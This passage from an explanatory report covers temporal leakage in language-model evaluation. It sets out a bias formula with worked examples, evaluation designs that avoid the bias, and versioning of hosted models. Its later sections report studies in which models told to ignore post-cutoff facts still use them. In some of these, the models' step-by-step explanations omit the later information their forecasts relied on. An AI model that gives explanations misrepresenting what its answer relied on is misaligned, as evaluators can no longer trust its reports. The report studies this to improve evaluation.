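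An answer about the past can reflect later events even if every fact in it was public at the time. Suppose someone in 2024 answers a question about the important chip companies of 1995 using only facts that were public that year, but begins with Nvidia, then a two-year-old company that had just released its first graphics chip. Few people in 1995 would have put Nvidia ahead of Intel. The content date should be 2024, because the choice of facts reflects what happened later. In a backtest, a model tuned on many such answers could pick Nvidia's shares for a portfolio in 2000 without having learned any later facts.

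He and colleagues anticipated this, and their filter also rejects subjects that became important only after 1999. It would probably catch the Nvidia answer, but it would miss omissions because it screens one example at a time. If answers about the banks of 1995 tend to leave out the ones that later failed, no single answer would look suspicious. Limiting the teacher's vocabulary doesn't prevent this either, since the teacher still determines which facts in a document the questions cover.

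### What tuning does to an earlier leak

Tuning can also change the effect of text that leaked in pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied this with small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion). They continued the pretraining of each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, once with a clean mixture and once with a contaminated one. The contaminated mixture had five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks), scattered through its first 2 billion tokens.

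Both versions then received identical post-training on the benchmarks' separate training questions. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Others used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above their average.

The contaminated version's scores jumped when it was trained on the test questions but fell back as pretraining continued. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the two versions scored about the same. Post-training brought the difference back, and the contaminated version then led by more than 2 percentage points in every reported comparison except supervised fine-tuning of the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K. The largest lead was 4 points.

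These differences are small compared with the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If two models each answer about half of them correctly, Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a 95% interval of ±3.8 points around the difference. This interval may be too wide, because the formula treats the scores as independent although both models answer the same questions, but it also ignores random variation between training runs, which would widen it. A single 2-point lead is therefore weak evidence, but nearly all the comparisons favour the contaminated version, which is more convincing. The most likely explanation is that continued pretraining hid the effect of the leak without erasing it, and that post-training revived it.

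After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated version did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, it also did better, by a smaller margin, on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim had not leaked. They take this as a sign of more general skill, but the GSMPlus result is weaker evidence because its questions are altered versions of those in GSM8K.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures loss instead of accuracy and adds the test questions during the original pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning on the training questions of MATH, another mathematics benchmark, lowered the loss on the test questions if the pretraining data contained fewer than about ten copies of the test set. With more copies, fine-tuning raised the loss. Perhaps a model that has memorised the test solutions has little left to learn from similar ones,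 and fine-tuning disrupts its memory. Fine-tuning can therefore partly hide a heavy leak when the leak is measured by loss.

An evaluator who finds no sign of leakage in a base model therefore can't assume that the tuned version is unaffected. It is less clear how far these results apply to news, because Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies of each test question and then trained the models on very similar questions. They didn't test what happens when a headline appears once in pretraining and the model then goes through general chat tuning.

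### Training on later documents on purpose

Training on later documents is sometimes legitimate. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, built a benchmark in which a system reads machine learning papers on a topic up to a certain date and proposes five research ideas. A language model then checks whether papers from roughly the next four months match those ideas. The cutoff is part of the forecasting question and does not indicate when the forecasting model's training data end.

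A forecaster called MDF was trained on rounds of this task whose outcomes were already known. GPT-5.4 summarizes each paper that appeared after a round's cutoff as a research direction, a way of developing it and a problem to solve. MDF learns to predict these summaries from a record of earlier research. A reinforcement learning stage then rewards it for ideas that match the later papers.

A forecaster has to learn from how past questions turned out, so the later papers serve as the answers to its training questions. Li and colleagues consider this legitimate only if none of those papers are also answers in the evaluation. A training round can have an earlier cutoff than an evaluation round and still share answers with it. For example, a training round with a cutoff of 1 July 2024 uses papers up to 31 October. An evaluation round with a cutoff of 1 August uses papers from 2 August to 30 November,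 so the forecaster would already have trained on three months of the answers. With monthly rounds, the first evaluation without overlap has a cutoff of 1 November.

An audit must therefore compare the dates and identifiers of all papers used as training answers or for rewards with those of the papers used in evaluation. Using different topics for training and evaluation would not reliably keep the two sets of papers separate, because one paper can belong to several of the benchmark's 52 topics.

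Li and colleagues can't confirm that MDF passes this audit, because the results they evaluated don't include a complete training record. At least one of MDF's five ideas matched a later paper in 54.5% of rounds, compared with 94.9% for the best prompting method on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Any overlap between the training and evaluation papers gave MDF no obvious advantage, but a low score doesn't prove that there was none. Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining data may also have included some of the evaluation papers, and an audit of MDF's training data would not reveal this.

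## The leakage term in expected loss

Leaked text can enter at any stage of training, but how much it distorts an evaluation also depends on how the evaluator chose the test documents. Ludwig and colleagues derive this dependence in their Lemma 1. On average, the measured loss equals the target loss plus a leakage term. This term is zero if, for instance, the evaluator draws the test documents at random from the population of interest.

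### The research context

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's average loss on all financial headlines from June and July, and let r be one of those headlines. Dᵣ is 1 if the evaluator chooses the headline for the test, and Tᵣ is 1 if the model trained on it; otherwise each is 0. Outsiders usually don't know whether the model trained on a headline, so Ludwig and colleagues treat Tᵣ as a random variable and write tᵣ for its actual value. For the bank's headline of 31 July, tᵣ is 1 if the developer added the summer's news to the training data in October. Without subscripts, D and T are the full lists of these indicators, and t is the actual training set.

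The model is fixed. The developer trained it on t, and its loss on headline r is a fixed number, ℓᵣ, which can be a next-token loss or a forecast error. Lemma 1 therefore doesn't compare the model with one that never saw the leaked text, which is a separate problem.

Ludwig and colleagues call the joint distribution of D and T the research context, written Q. It combines the evaluator's procedure for choosing documents with the evaluator's uncertainty about the training data. Because Q is a joint distribution, it can also describe dependence between D and T. For example, a headline that many websites reprint is easier for the evaluator to find and more likely to be in the developer's crawl.

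### What Assumption 1 rules out

The lemma rests on Assumption 1, which has two parts. Part (i) is that documents are independent of each other:

Q(D = d, T = t) = ∏ Q(Dᵣ = dᵣ, Tᵣ = tᵣ)

The product has one factor per document, so the evaluator learns nothing about one headline from knowing that the developer trained on another. For the same document, Dᵣ and Tᵣ can still be strongly related, and leakage bias comes from this relation between selection and training. The probabilities can also differ between documents, so an evaluator may favour headlines about banks, for example.

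Part (i) rules out training data that arrive in bundles, as they often do in practice. A crawler that downloads one page of a news site usually downloads many others, and a developer who removes duplicates drops one copy because another is present. The assumption is therefore only an approximation. Without it, a similar result would still hold, but each ratio would involve the probability of the whole training set instead of the probability that one document is in it, and nobody could say much about the probability of the whole set.

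Part (ii) concerns the size of the sample:

E[Σ Dᵣ] = E[Σ Dᵣ | T = t]

Knowing the actual training set does not change the number of documents the evaluator expects to collect. An evaluator could break this rule by discarding every headline the model can recite and not replacing it, because a larger leak would then leave a smaller sample.

### Deriving the term with Bayes' rule

As the population grows, the measured loss approaches the expected total loss divided by the expected number of documents, both conditional on the actual training set t. The derivation concerns this limit. The loss measured on a real sample of 100 headlines will be somewhat above or below it by chance.

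Given t, the evaluator chooses headline r with probability Q(Dᵣ = 1 | T = t). Since documents are independent, only the headline's own membership matters, and the probability becomes Q(Dᵣ = 1 | Tᵣ = tᵣ). Bayes' rule then turns the condition around:

Q(Dᵣ = 1 | Tᵣ = tᵣ) = Q(Dᵣ = 1) · Q(Tᵣ = tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / Q(Tᵣ = tᵣ)

The fraction on the right is the membership ratio, ρᵣ. It is the probability of the headline's actual status, in the training set or not, given that the evaluator chose it, divided by the probability of that status before we know about the choice. If knowing that the evaluator chose a headline makes it more probable that the model trained on it, ρᵣ is above one for headlines in the training set and below one for the others.

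Let n be the expected number of chosen documents. The target loss weights each document by its overall chance of selection, and the measured loss weights it by the same chance multiplied by ρᵣ:

target loss = (1/n) · Σ Q(Dᵣ = 1) · ℓᵣ

measured loss = (1/n) · Σ Q(Dᵣ = 1) · ρᵣ · ℓᵣ

Subtracting one from the other gives the leakage term:

measured loss − target loss = (1/n) · Σ Q(Dᵣ = 1) · (ρᵣ − 1) · ℓᵣ = (1/n) · E[Σ Dᵣ (ρᵣ − 1) ℓᵣ]

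The last step holds because Q(Dᵣ = 1) is the expected value of Dᵣ. Ludwig and colleagues state the lemma for total losses, without dividing by n, and their proof uses only the independence of documents. The assumption about sample size lets both averages have the same denominator.

If every document has the same overall chance of selection, the target loss is the plain average over the population. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the kinds of documents the evaluator tends to choose.

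### An example with 1,000 headlines

Suppose the population has 1,000 headlines and a finance website reprints each one independently with probability 0.2. It happens to reprint exactly 200. The developer crawls the website, so the model trains on those 200 and on none of the other 800. The evaluator collects headlines with a search engine, which finds each reprinted headline with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.075. The evaluator knows nothing about the reprints and wants to estimate the model's average loss over all 1,000.

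| | Headlines in the training set | Other headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the population | 200 | 800 |
| Loss on each | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected number in the sample | 40 | 60 |
| Probability of this membership | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability given selection | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Membership ratio | 2 | 0.75 |

The target loss is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.8. The measured loss is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.6. To get the leakage term from the formula, note that a headline's overall chance of selection is 0.1 and the expected sample size is 100:

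(1/100) · [200 × 0.1 × (2 − 1) × 1.0 + 800 × 0.1 × (0.75 − 1) × 2.0] = (20 − 40)/100 = −0.2

A random sample of 100 headlines would contain about 20 from the training set. This sample contains 40, so 20 headlines with a loss of 1.0 have replaced 20 with a loss of 2.0. This lowers the total loss by 20 and the average by 0.2.

With only two groups, the evaluator can get the same answer by subtracting the share of training headlines in the population from their share in the sample, then multiplying by the difference in average loss between the groups: (0.4 − 0.2) × (1.0 − 2.0) = −0.2.

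The size of the leakage term depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose another evaluator wants the average loss on headlines as people see them through this search engine, where reprinted ones are more prominent. For the same model, that loss is 1.6, and the same sample measures it correctly, so the leakage term is zero.

### The term as a covariance

The leakage term is the covariance between the membership ratio and the loss, with each document weighted by its overall chance of selection. It measures whether the two tend to be high together, and it equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

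This is because the ratios average to one, which in the example is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. The average of ratio times loss is the measured loss, and the average ratio times the average loss is the target loss. Their difference in the example is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2.

The ratios average to one because of the assumption about sample size, which the formal statement requires to be constant only for the actual training set t. Ludwig and colleagues describe the assumption as holding irrespective of the model's training data, which is too strong if taken literally. If the model in the example had trained on one more headline, the expected sample would grow by 0.2 − 0.075 = 0.125 documents. Keeping the size constant for every possible training set would require giving each headline the same chance of selection whether or not the model trained on it, and there would then be no leakage term.

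The leakage term is a covariance, so its magnitude can't exceed the product of the standard deviations of the ratio and the loss. In the example, these are 0.5 and 0.4, so the limit is 0.2, and the term reaches it. If the loss also varied for reasons unrelated to training, the term would fall short of the limit.

Survey statisticians have a similar formula for samples that don't represent a population. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, write the error of a sample average as

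sample average − population average = Cov(δ, Y) / f

where δ is 1 for units in the sample and 0 for the rest, Y is the quantity of interest, and f is the fraction of the population in the sample. For a sample with 40 training headlines and 60 others, the covariance between selection and loss is −0.02 and f is 0.1, which again gives −0.2. The formula is exact for any single sample and covers every source of error, including chance. Lemma 1 isolates the part that comes from the link between selection and training.

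The survey formula also shows that even a weak correlation between selection and loss can bias the measured loss. In the example, the correlation is only about −0.17. If the evaluator chose 100 headlines from a population of a million with the same spread of losses, a correlation of −0.005 would be enough to lower the measured loss by 0.2. A larger sample does not remove the bias. If the evaluator uses the same search engine to collect ten times as many headlines from a population ten times as large, the random error shrinks but the bias stays at −0.2.

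### When the term is negative, zero or positive

Authors differ on the order of subtraction. Ludwig and colleagues put the target loss on the left of their equation, so their correction has a minus sign in front of it and comes to +0.2 in the example. They therefore describe a positive value as one where the measured loss overstates the model's performance. The formulas above subtract the target loss from the measured loss, which makes the same bias −0.2. Under either convention, over-sampling documents that the model trained on and predicts well makes the measured loss too low.

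The table varies the example. In every row, the model trained on 200 of the 1,000 documents.

| Case | Training documents in a sample of 100 | Average loss on training documents | Average loss on the others | Target loss | Measured loss | Leakage term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine favours training documents | 40 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Random draw | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
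| Both groups equally hard on average | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Evaluator partly avoids training documents | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | +0.1 |
| Training documents are harder | 40 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | +0.2 |

An evaluator who picks obscure sources that the developer's crawler probably missed might get a sample with too few training documents. The measured loss is then higher than the loss over the whole population, and the model looks worse than it is.

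Training documents can be harder to predict than the rest, for example when they are technical reports full of unusual terms. Training on such a report might reduce its loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and still leave it harder to predict than an ordinary headline the model has never seen. Over-sampling these reports raises the measured loss even though training lowered the loss on every one of them. The leakage term compares different documents under the same model, so its sign doesn't show whether training helped.

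For the same reason, a leakage term of zero doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the leaked text. Suppose half of the 200 training documents are headlines, on which training lowered the loss from 2.0 to 1.0, and the other half are the technical reports. The average loss on the training documents is then 2.0, the same as on the other 800. If the evaluator over-samples both kinds equally, the term is zero, even though training lowered the loss on every leaked document by 1.0.

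### The comparison with omitted-variable bias

Ludwig and colleagues compare the evaluator's uncertainty about the training data to omitted-variable bias, a standard problem in regression. Suppose an economist estimates how much an extra year of school raises wages but has no data on ability. If abler people stay in school longer and would earn more anyway, the estimated effect of schooling includes some of the effect of ability. Leaving out ability would not bias the estimate if ability had no effect on wages or no relation to schooling.

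The missing variable in an evaluation is whether the model trained on each document. It biases the measured loss if it is related to both the evaluator's choice of documents and the loss. Drawing documents at random removes the first relationship, and equal average difficulty removes the second in the table's third case.

The resemblance extends to the formula in *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021), which writes many common estimates as weighted averages of the outcome. Leaving out a variable causes one error in the predicted outcome and another in the weights, and the bias is the covariance between the two errors. In Lemma 1, ρᵣ − 1 is likewise an error in the weight the sample gives to a document.

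An omitted variable can therefore explain much of the variation in both the treatment and the outcome of a regression and still cause no bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example with a standard normal hidden variable U, where the treatment is U² and the outcome is a multiple of the treatment plus U. The hidden variable accounts for all the variation in the treatment and all the remaining variation in the outcome. But U is distributed symmetrically around zero, so it is uncorrelated with U², and the bias is zero. Similarly, in the mixture of leaked headlines and technical reports, the evaluator over-samples both, and the low losses on the headlines cancel out the high losses on the reports.

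The comparison also suggests a remedy, but evaluators mostly can't use it because they would have to know which texts the model trained on. An economist who obtains data on ability can add it to the regression. Kim and Wang correct unrepresentative samples by weighting each unit by the frequency of its characteristics in the population divided by their frequency in the sample. If the characteristic is training-set membership, this weight is one divided by the membership ratio. In the example, each training headline would count for 0.5 and each of the others for 1.33, which brings the measured loss back to 1.8.

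### What Proposition 1 requires

Ludwig and colleagues say that a model "generalizes" in a research context if its expected loss on the evaluator's documents, given the actual training set, equals the expected loss without that condition. In the terms used here, measured loss equals target loss on average. Proposition 1 states that this happens if and only if

E[Σ Dᵣ (ρᵣ − 1) ℓᵣ] = 0

They call this condition "no training leakage". It applies to the whole sum, so it is weaker than the independence condition, which requires every ratio to be one. If every ratio is one, the sum is zero for any losses. Otherwise, it is zero only if the losses happen to balance, as in the example with the technical reports. An evaluator who doesn't know the training data can't check for such a balance and has no reason to expect it, so in practice the independence condition is the one worth aiming for.

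In their introduction, Ludwig and colleagues describe the condition more simply, as "no overlap" between the training data and the researcher's dataset. This isn't equivalent to Proposition 1. With a random draw, about 20 of the 100 sampled headlines overlap with the training data, and the leakage term is zero. If the evaluator could exclude every training headline, there would be no overlap, but the measured loss would be 2.0 and the leakage term +0.2.

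As in the running example, the right version depends on the target. It is Proposition 1 for the average over all 1,000 headlines and "no overlap" for the loss on new text, because 2.0 is then the better answer and a random draw would give 1.8. Most people who test a model on documents dated after its cutoff probably want the loss on new text, which a leakage term of zero may not give them.

Ludwig and colleagues also ask when a model would count as a general-purpose technology for prediction, meaning that it generalizes in every research context. A high score on a benchmark or an entrance exam doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show how a particular evaluator's documents relate to the training data. The requirement is also hard to meet, because if a model does better on its training documents than on others, some evaluator can over-sample those documents and get a loss that is too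 low. Better models don't solve this problem, so the evaluator has to solve it by choosing the documents well.

### The model as a black box

Ludwig and colleagues define a language model as a training algorithm, which turns a training set into a text generator, together with that generator, which turns a prompt into a response. They make no assumptions about how either works, so Lemma 1 applies to the models of 2026 as well as those of 2024. This generality is useful because developers keep the details of their models secret, the models have billions of parameters, and new designs appear so often that a result relying on one would soon be out of date.

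The definition helps explain why evaluators can't remove leakage by changing the prompt. The prompt's wording is part of the text generator, so rewording it can change the losses ℓᵣ, but the model has still trained on t. When Ludwig and colleagues repeated their completion tests with an instruction to ignore information from after the relevant date, GPT-4o completed 73 headlines exactly, up from 60, and 330 bills, down from 344.

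Lemma 1 holds equally for a model that memorised its whole training set and for one that learned almost nothing from it, so it gives no estimate of the bias. To calculate the term, an evaluator would need the membership ratios and the losses on both groups of documents. The evaluator can measure the loss on each chosen document but can't tell which group the document belongs to. The covariance limit doesn't help much either, because the sample indicates how much the losses vary but not how much the ratios do.

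Membership is also a crude measure of what the model learned. Tᵣ is 1 whether the training data contained the bank's headline once or fifty times, and it is 0 if the headline was absent, even if the model learned the earnings figure from another article.

Researchers who want to estimate or detect the bias therefore add assumptions about the model. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) assumes that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the actual outcome. If the honest forecast is 60% for an event that then happens, a leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 80% and reduces the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04. In general, the leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error, so a leak with w = 0.3 removes 51% of it. The formula shows how much a partial leak can improve a score, but it doesn't cover leaks that mislead the model,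 such as an early report that turned out to be false.

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a revised version of the paper with the Kodak example, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) treat a forecast as the sum of a legitimate prediction and a contamination term that grows with how strongly the model recalls the outcome. They estimate recall by asking the model whether a company's share price rose on a given date, without showing it any news. They conclude that the model is using what it remembers if its forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger. This method requires no access to the training data, but it assumes that the answers to the recall question are a good measure of memory. Lemma 1 does not need this assumption.

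## When choosing a document says nothing about its training history

Evaluators can seldom calculate the leakage term, but they can sometimes choose documents in a way that makes it zero. The independence condition states when this works. For every document r that the evaluator might choose,

Q(Tᵣ = tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) = Q(Tᵣ = tᵣ)

If learning that the evaluator chose a headline does not change the probability that the model trained on it, every membership ratio is one. By Lemma 1, the leakage term is then zero whatever the losses are.

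The equation holds if it is already certain whether the headline was in the training data, because the evaluator's choice then adds no information. It also holds if it is certain whether the evaluator will choose the headline. If both are uncertain, the evaluator has to choose independently of anything related to training, which in practice means at random. Ludwig and colleagues describe designs of each kind. Each design depends on a factual premise that the evaluator must be able to defend.

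### Documents written after the weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on 1 July and an evaluator tests the model on headlines written from 2 July onwards. The model cannot have trained on any of these headlines, so the evaluator can take them from the most popular news sites without causing leakage.

Ludwig and colleagues mistakenly write this case as qᵣᵀ(tᵣ) = 0. They evidently mean that the probability of the model having trained on the document is 0. But they define qᵣᵀ(tᵣ) as the probability of the document's actual status, which is 1 for a document that cannot be in the training data. A value of 0 would make the membership ratio 0/0.

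The evaluator has the weights file, so they can easily check that the weights are fixed. The documents' dates are less reliable, because a headline that a website posts on 5 July may repeat one from June.

The design can also leave too little data to test on. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, consider the design correct, and they count from a model's release because they find the term "cutoff" too vague. But they forecast macroeconomic data, and few new figures have been published since the release of any current model. The United States publishes GDP growth quarterly, so a year-old model has about four new figures to predict, while an evaluator who uses headlines can collect thousands in a week.

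### Documents that never left their archive

Researchers can also be certain that a model was not trained on confidential documents, however recent the model is. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a researcher who uses administrative case notes to predict whether a defendant will be released before trial. If nobody outside the agency has ever had the notes, no developer can have trained on them.

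This design requires the evaluator to know who has had copies of the documents, because failing to find them online is not enough. The December 2024 version of the paper suggested courtroom transcripts, doctors' notes and pupils' English assignments, which aren't equally safe. Many court transcripts are public records. A pupil may have pasted an essay into a chatbot or copied part of it from a website. Doctors' notes are probably the safest of the three, unless the hospital has licensed them to a data company.

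### Random draws and complete populations

A random draw works even if the model trained on many of the documents. In Ludwig and colleagues' example, a researcher has a complete collection of economics papers from 2000 to 2020 and wants to know how well a model predicts citation counts from abstracts. She draws the test papers with a random number generator, which has no connection to OpenAI's choice of training data. If the model trained on 70% of the collection, it also trained on about 70% of her sample.

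The premise is that the list is complete and nobody alters the sample afterwards. If a researcher drops papers whose abstracts she can't find online, she removes the ones a crawler is most likely to have missed. Dropping papers the model declines to answer questions about can have a similar effect.

The measured loss still varies by chance from sample to sample. In the earlier example, the model trained on 200 of 1,000 headlines, so a random sample of 100 contains 20 of them on average. A sample with 16 or 24 would not be unusual, and either count would shift the measured loss by 0.04.

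In their bill experiment, Ludwig and colleagues drew 10,000 bills at random from those in a database that were introduced between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o's 91.2% accuracy is therefore a fair estimate of its accuracy on all the database's bills from those years, even though it could recite some of them. The paper presents the result as an example of training leakage, but by its own Proposition 1 the leakage term is zero for this population. The figure would mislead someone who wanted to know GPT-4o's accuracy on next year's bills, because the sample contains only old ones.

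If the researcher tests the model on every bill in the database, every bill is certain to be selected, so the condition holds trivially. The 2024 version states as a corollary that there is no leakage if every document's probability of selection is either 0 or 1. Taken literally, the corollary also covers 100 headlines that an evaluator picked by hand, if the evaluator defines the population as those 100. The measured loss is then correct for those headlines but supports no conclusion about any others. Ludwig and colleagues accept this limit, and the 2024 version describes the case as largely incompatible with the purpose of prediction.

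### When selection and training have a common cause

The condition fails when something makes a document both easier for the evaluator to find and more likely to be in the training data. Fame is the most common example. Crawlers tend to reach pages that many other pages link to, and search engines show the same pages first. This is how the search engine in the earlier example biased the measured loss.

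The bias can be larger when the test sample and the training data come from the same source. Ludwig and colleagues drew their 10,000 headlines from a public file of nearly 4 million, which any developer could also have downloaded. Suppose that each 2019 headline had a 50% chance of entering this file, and that the developer trained on the whole file and on no other headlines from that year. The model then trained on every headline in the sample but on only half of the year's headlines, so the membership ratio for the sampled ones is 1/0.5 = 2. If the loss is 1.0 on training headlines and 2.0 on others, the target loss for the year is 1.5 and the measured loss is 1.0. The measured loss is 0.5 too low because the sample was drawn at random from the file rather than from all of the year's headlines.

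As an example of failure, Ludwig and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to predict returns from future headlines but tests a model trained through 2025 on headlines from 2024. They expect leakage because the researcher and the developer both had access to the 2024 headlines. They are right to warn against this test, but access alone doesn't break the independence condition. If the researcher draws at random from all 2024 headlines, the leakage term is zero for that population, and the mistake is testing on 2024 headlines instead of future ones. Access also makes the leakage term nonzero if the researcher and the developer used the same file or the same prominent websites.

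### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer could retrain it without changing its name. In the running example, if the developer retrains the model in October, an evaluator who tests it in November and relies on its original release date will wrongly treat the bank's July headline as new.

Sending test documents to a provider can also break the condition. If the provider's data policy allows training on them, the evaluator's choice of a document makes it more likely that a later model will be trained on it. The first test is unaffected, because that model's weights already exist, but the problem arises when the evaluator reuses the documents to test the next model. Confidential case notes could lose their protection in the same way. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and others that researchers may have exposed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI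 through its chat interface and API, though exposure doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them.

Because of such risks, Ludwig and colleagues told economists in the 2024 version of their paper that they "absolutely must not" use closed models for prediction. They argued that outsiders can't know what the training data contain or what period they cover, partly because the developer may keep adjusting the model. The December 2025 version is milder. In it, they write that closed models "do not permit this solution" (using documents that postdate the weights), and their checklist advises researchers to "avoid relying on" such models. They still use an OpenAI model in their example of a random draw, which is appropriate because that design works with any training data. Complete populations and confidential documents don't require an open model either.

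The remaining disagreement is about new documents. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and that a changed model gets a new ID. If that is true, documents written after a model ID is released cannot be in that model's training data. The reasoning is the same as for published weights, except that the evaluator has to take the company's word that the weights have not changed.

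Evaluators also have to use a model name that always refers to the same version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ID ending in 20250929 is fixed, while the undated name points to the most recent dated version. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, undated names are fixed too. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that "chat-latest" points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses, and that OpenAI updated it on 24 June 2026. A release date is of little use for a name like that, because the model it points to can change.

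The main evidence against hosted models comes from Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), who sent the same prompt to GPT-4o in different months and got different results, although OpenAI had announced no changes. The 2024 version of Ludwig and colleagues' paper calls this a clear demonstration that developers keep adjusting closed models, but it doesn't show that the weights changed. Anthropic lists other parts of its service that can change while the weights stay the same, including safety classifiers and the rules for sampling tokens. Eliseev and Seleznev note that many systems don't guarantee identical answers even at settings that should remove all randomness. An evaluator can repeat some prompts at the start and end of a study to check for changes, but a difference won't show what caused it.

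A blanket ban therefore seems too strict. For anyone who trusts the provider, it is reasonable to test a model on documents from after its release, provided the test uses a pinned version and not a name that the provider can switch to a newer one. Published weights still have a clear advantage because others can repeat the test years later. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down the GPT-5.1 version dated 13 November 2025 on 1 April 2027.

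### Telling the model to ignore later facts

Evaluators who don't have enough new documents often use old ones and tell the model to ignore anything it learned from later text. This can't restore the independence condition, because an instruction can change the model's losses but not its training set. The leakage term would still be zero if the instruction made the model do exactly as well on documents it trained on as on the others, but evaluators can't check this without knowing which documents were in the training set.

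In the completion tests by Ludwig and colleagues, GPT-4o reproduced about as many bills and headlines with a date instruction as without one, so the text was still available to the model. One headline was about the broker Piper Jaffray raising its price target for Activision Blizzard to 62, a number that would be hard to guess from the first half of the headline.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest that the instruction worsened the results for headlines, but the rise from 60 to 73 is small enough to be chance. The model also didn't disobey when it recited a bill's description, because it was told to ignore information from after the bill's introduction, and the description was presumably public by then. The tests therefore don't show whether the model can ignore an outcome when told to.

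Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, tested that ability on models that are now old. They gave the model a cutoff date between September 2021 and September 2022 and asked for the share price of one of seven large technology companies exactly a year later. They included only prices the model could recall when asked directly, and counted an answer as a leak if it missed the true price by less than 3% of the price at the cutoff. The basic prompt named the cutoff date, and the stricter one also told the model not to use later information. The last two columns show the answers' average distance from human analysts' forecasts.

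| Model | Leaks, basic prompt | Leaks, with instruction | Distance from analysts, basic prompt | Distance, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% | $72 | $491 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% | $66 | $84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% | $78 | $85 |

The instruction's effect varied widely across models. GPT-4o's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because it avoided the true price by giving numbers far from anything an analyst had predicted, rather than by answering as a forecaster in 2022 would. On questions about the dates of unexpected events, GPT-4o with the instruction still leaked 38% of the time when the cutoff was a week before the event, compared with 3.5% when it was a year before.

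Eliseev and Seleznev devised a test that doesn't require the evaluator to know the right answer. One of their prompts sets the date at 15 May 2005, gives current figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and asks for the US central bank's interest rate a year later. The instructions rule out any knowledge from after May 2002 except those figures. A second prompt is identical except that it moves the date of the forecast far past the model's release. A model that follows the instructions should give the same range of forecasts both times, because it has the same information, but none of the models they tested did so.

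In the sample answer to the 2005 prompt, the model Kimi K2 uses the rate rises of the 1990s to forecast a rate of 5.0%, exactly the rate in May 2006. The match could be luck, and we can't tell from the explanation. The test is also imperfect, because a forecaster whose knowledge ended in 2002 might reasonably be less sure about the economy of the 2030s than about that of 2005, even with the same figures. Still, the failures are a good reason not to trust the instruction.

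### Simulated and real ignorance

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models that were told to ignore outcomes with models that didn't know them. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments and nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Of the questions, 201 resolved before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. The researchers told every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and asked for a probability three times per question. If the instruction worked, the Brier scores for the older and newer questions should be about equal.

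Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction narrowed this gap by 48% overall, by 91% in business but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contain much more text about elections and wars than about company figures.

A gap remained when the models were asked to reason step by step, even though an automated audit found no reference to later information in about 98% of the explanations. The remaining gap was larger for the three models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the other six (0.067). An explanation that doesn't mention later information is therefore poor evidence that the forecast didn't use any. Some failures were obvious. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified.

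The newer questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts that Metaculus users had made in the first two weeks of each question, and found nearly equal Brier scores of 0.232 for the older questions and 0.243 for the newer ones. This doesn't fully rule out a difference in difficulty, because the users had read the latest news, while a model that followed the instruction would have to forecast events in 2025 from what it knew at the start of 2023. That is harder than forecasting events in 2023, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might show some gap.

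A comparison between two models avoids this problem. GPT-5.1 has a cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has one around the end of that year. On questions from the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136, where lower is better. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, scoring 0.21 against 0.23. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff. Leakage is the best explanation for most of the gap, although 52% may somewhat overestimate what the instruction failed to suppress.

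### Training a model to respect a cutoff

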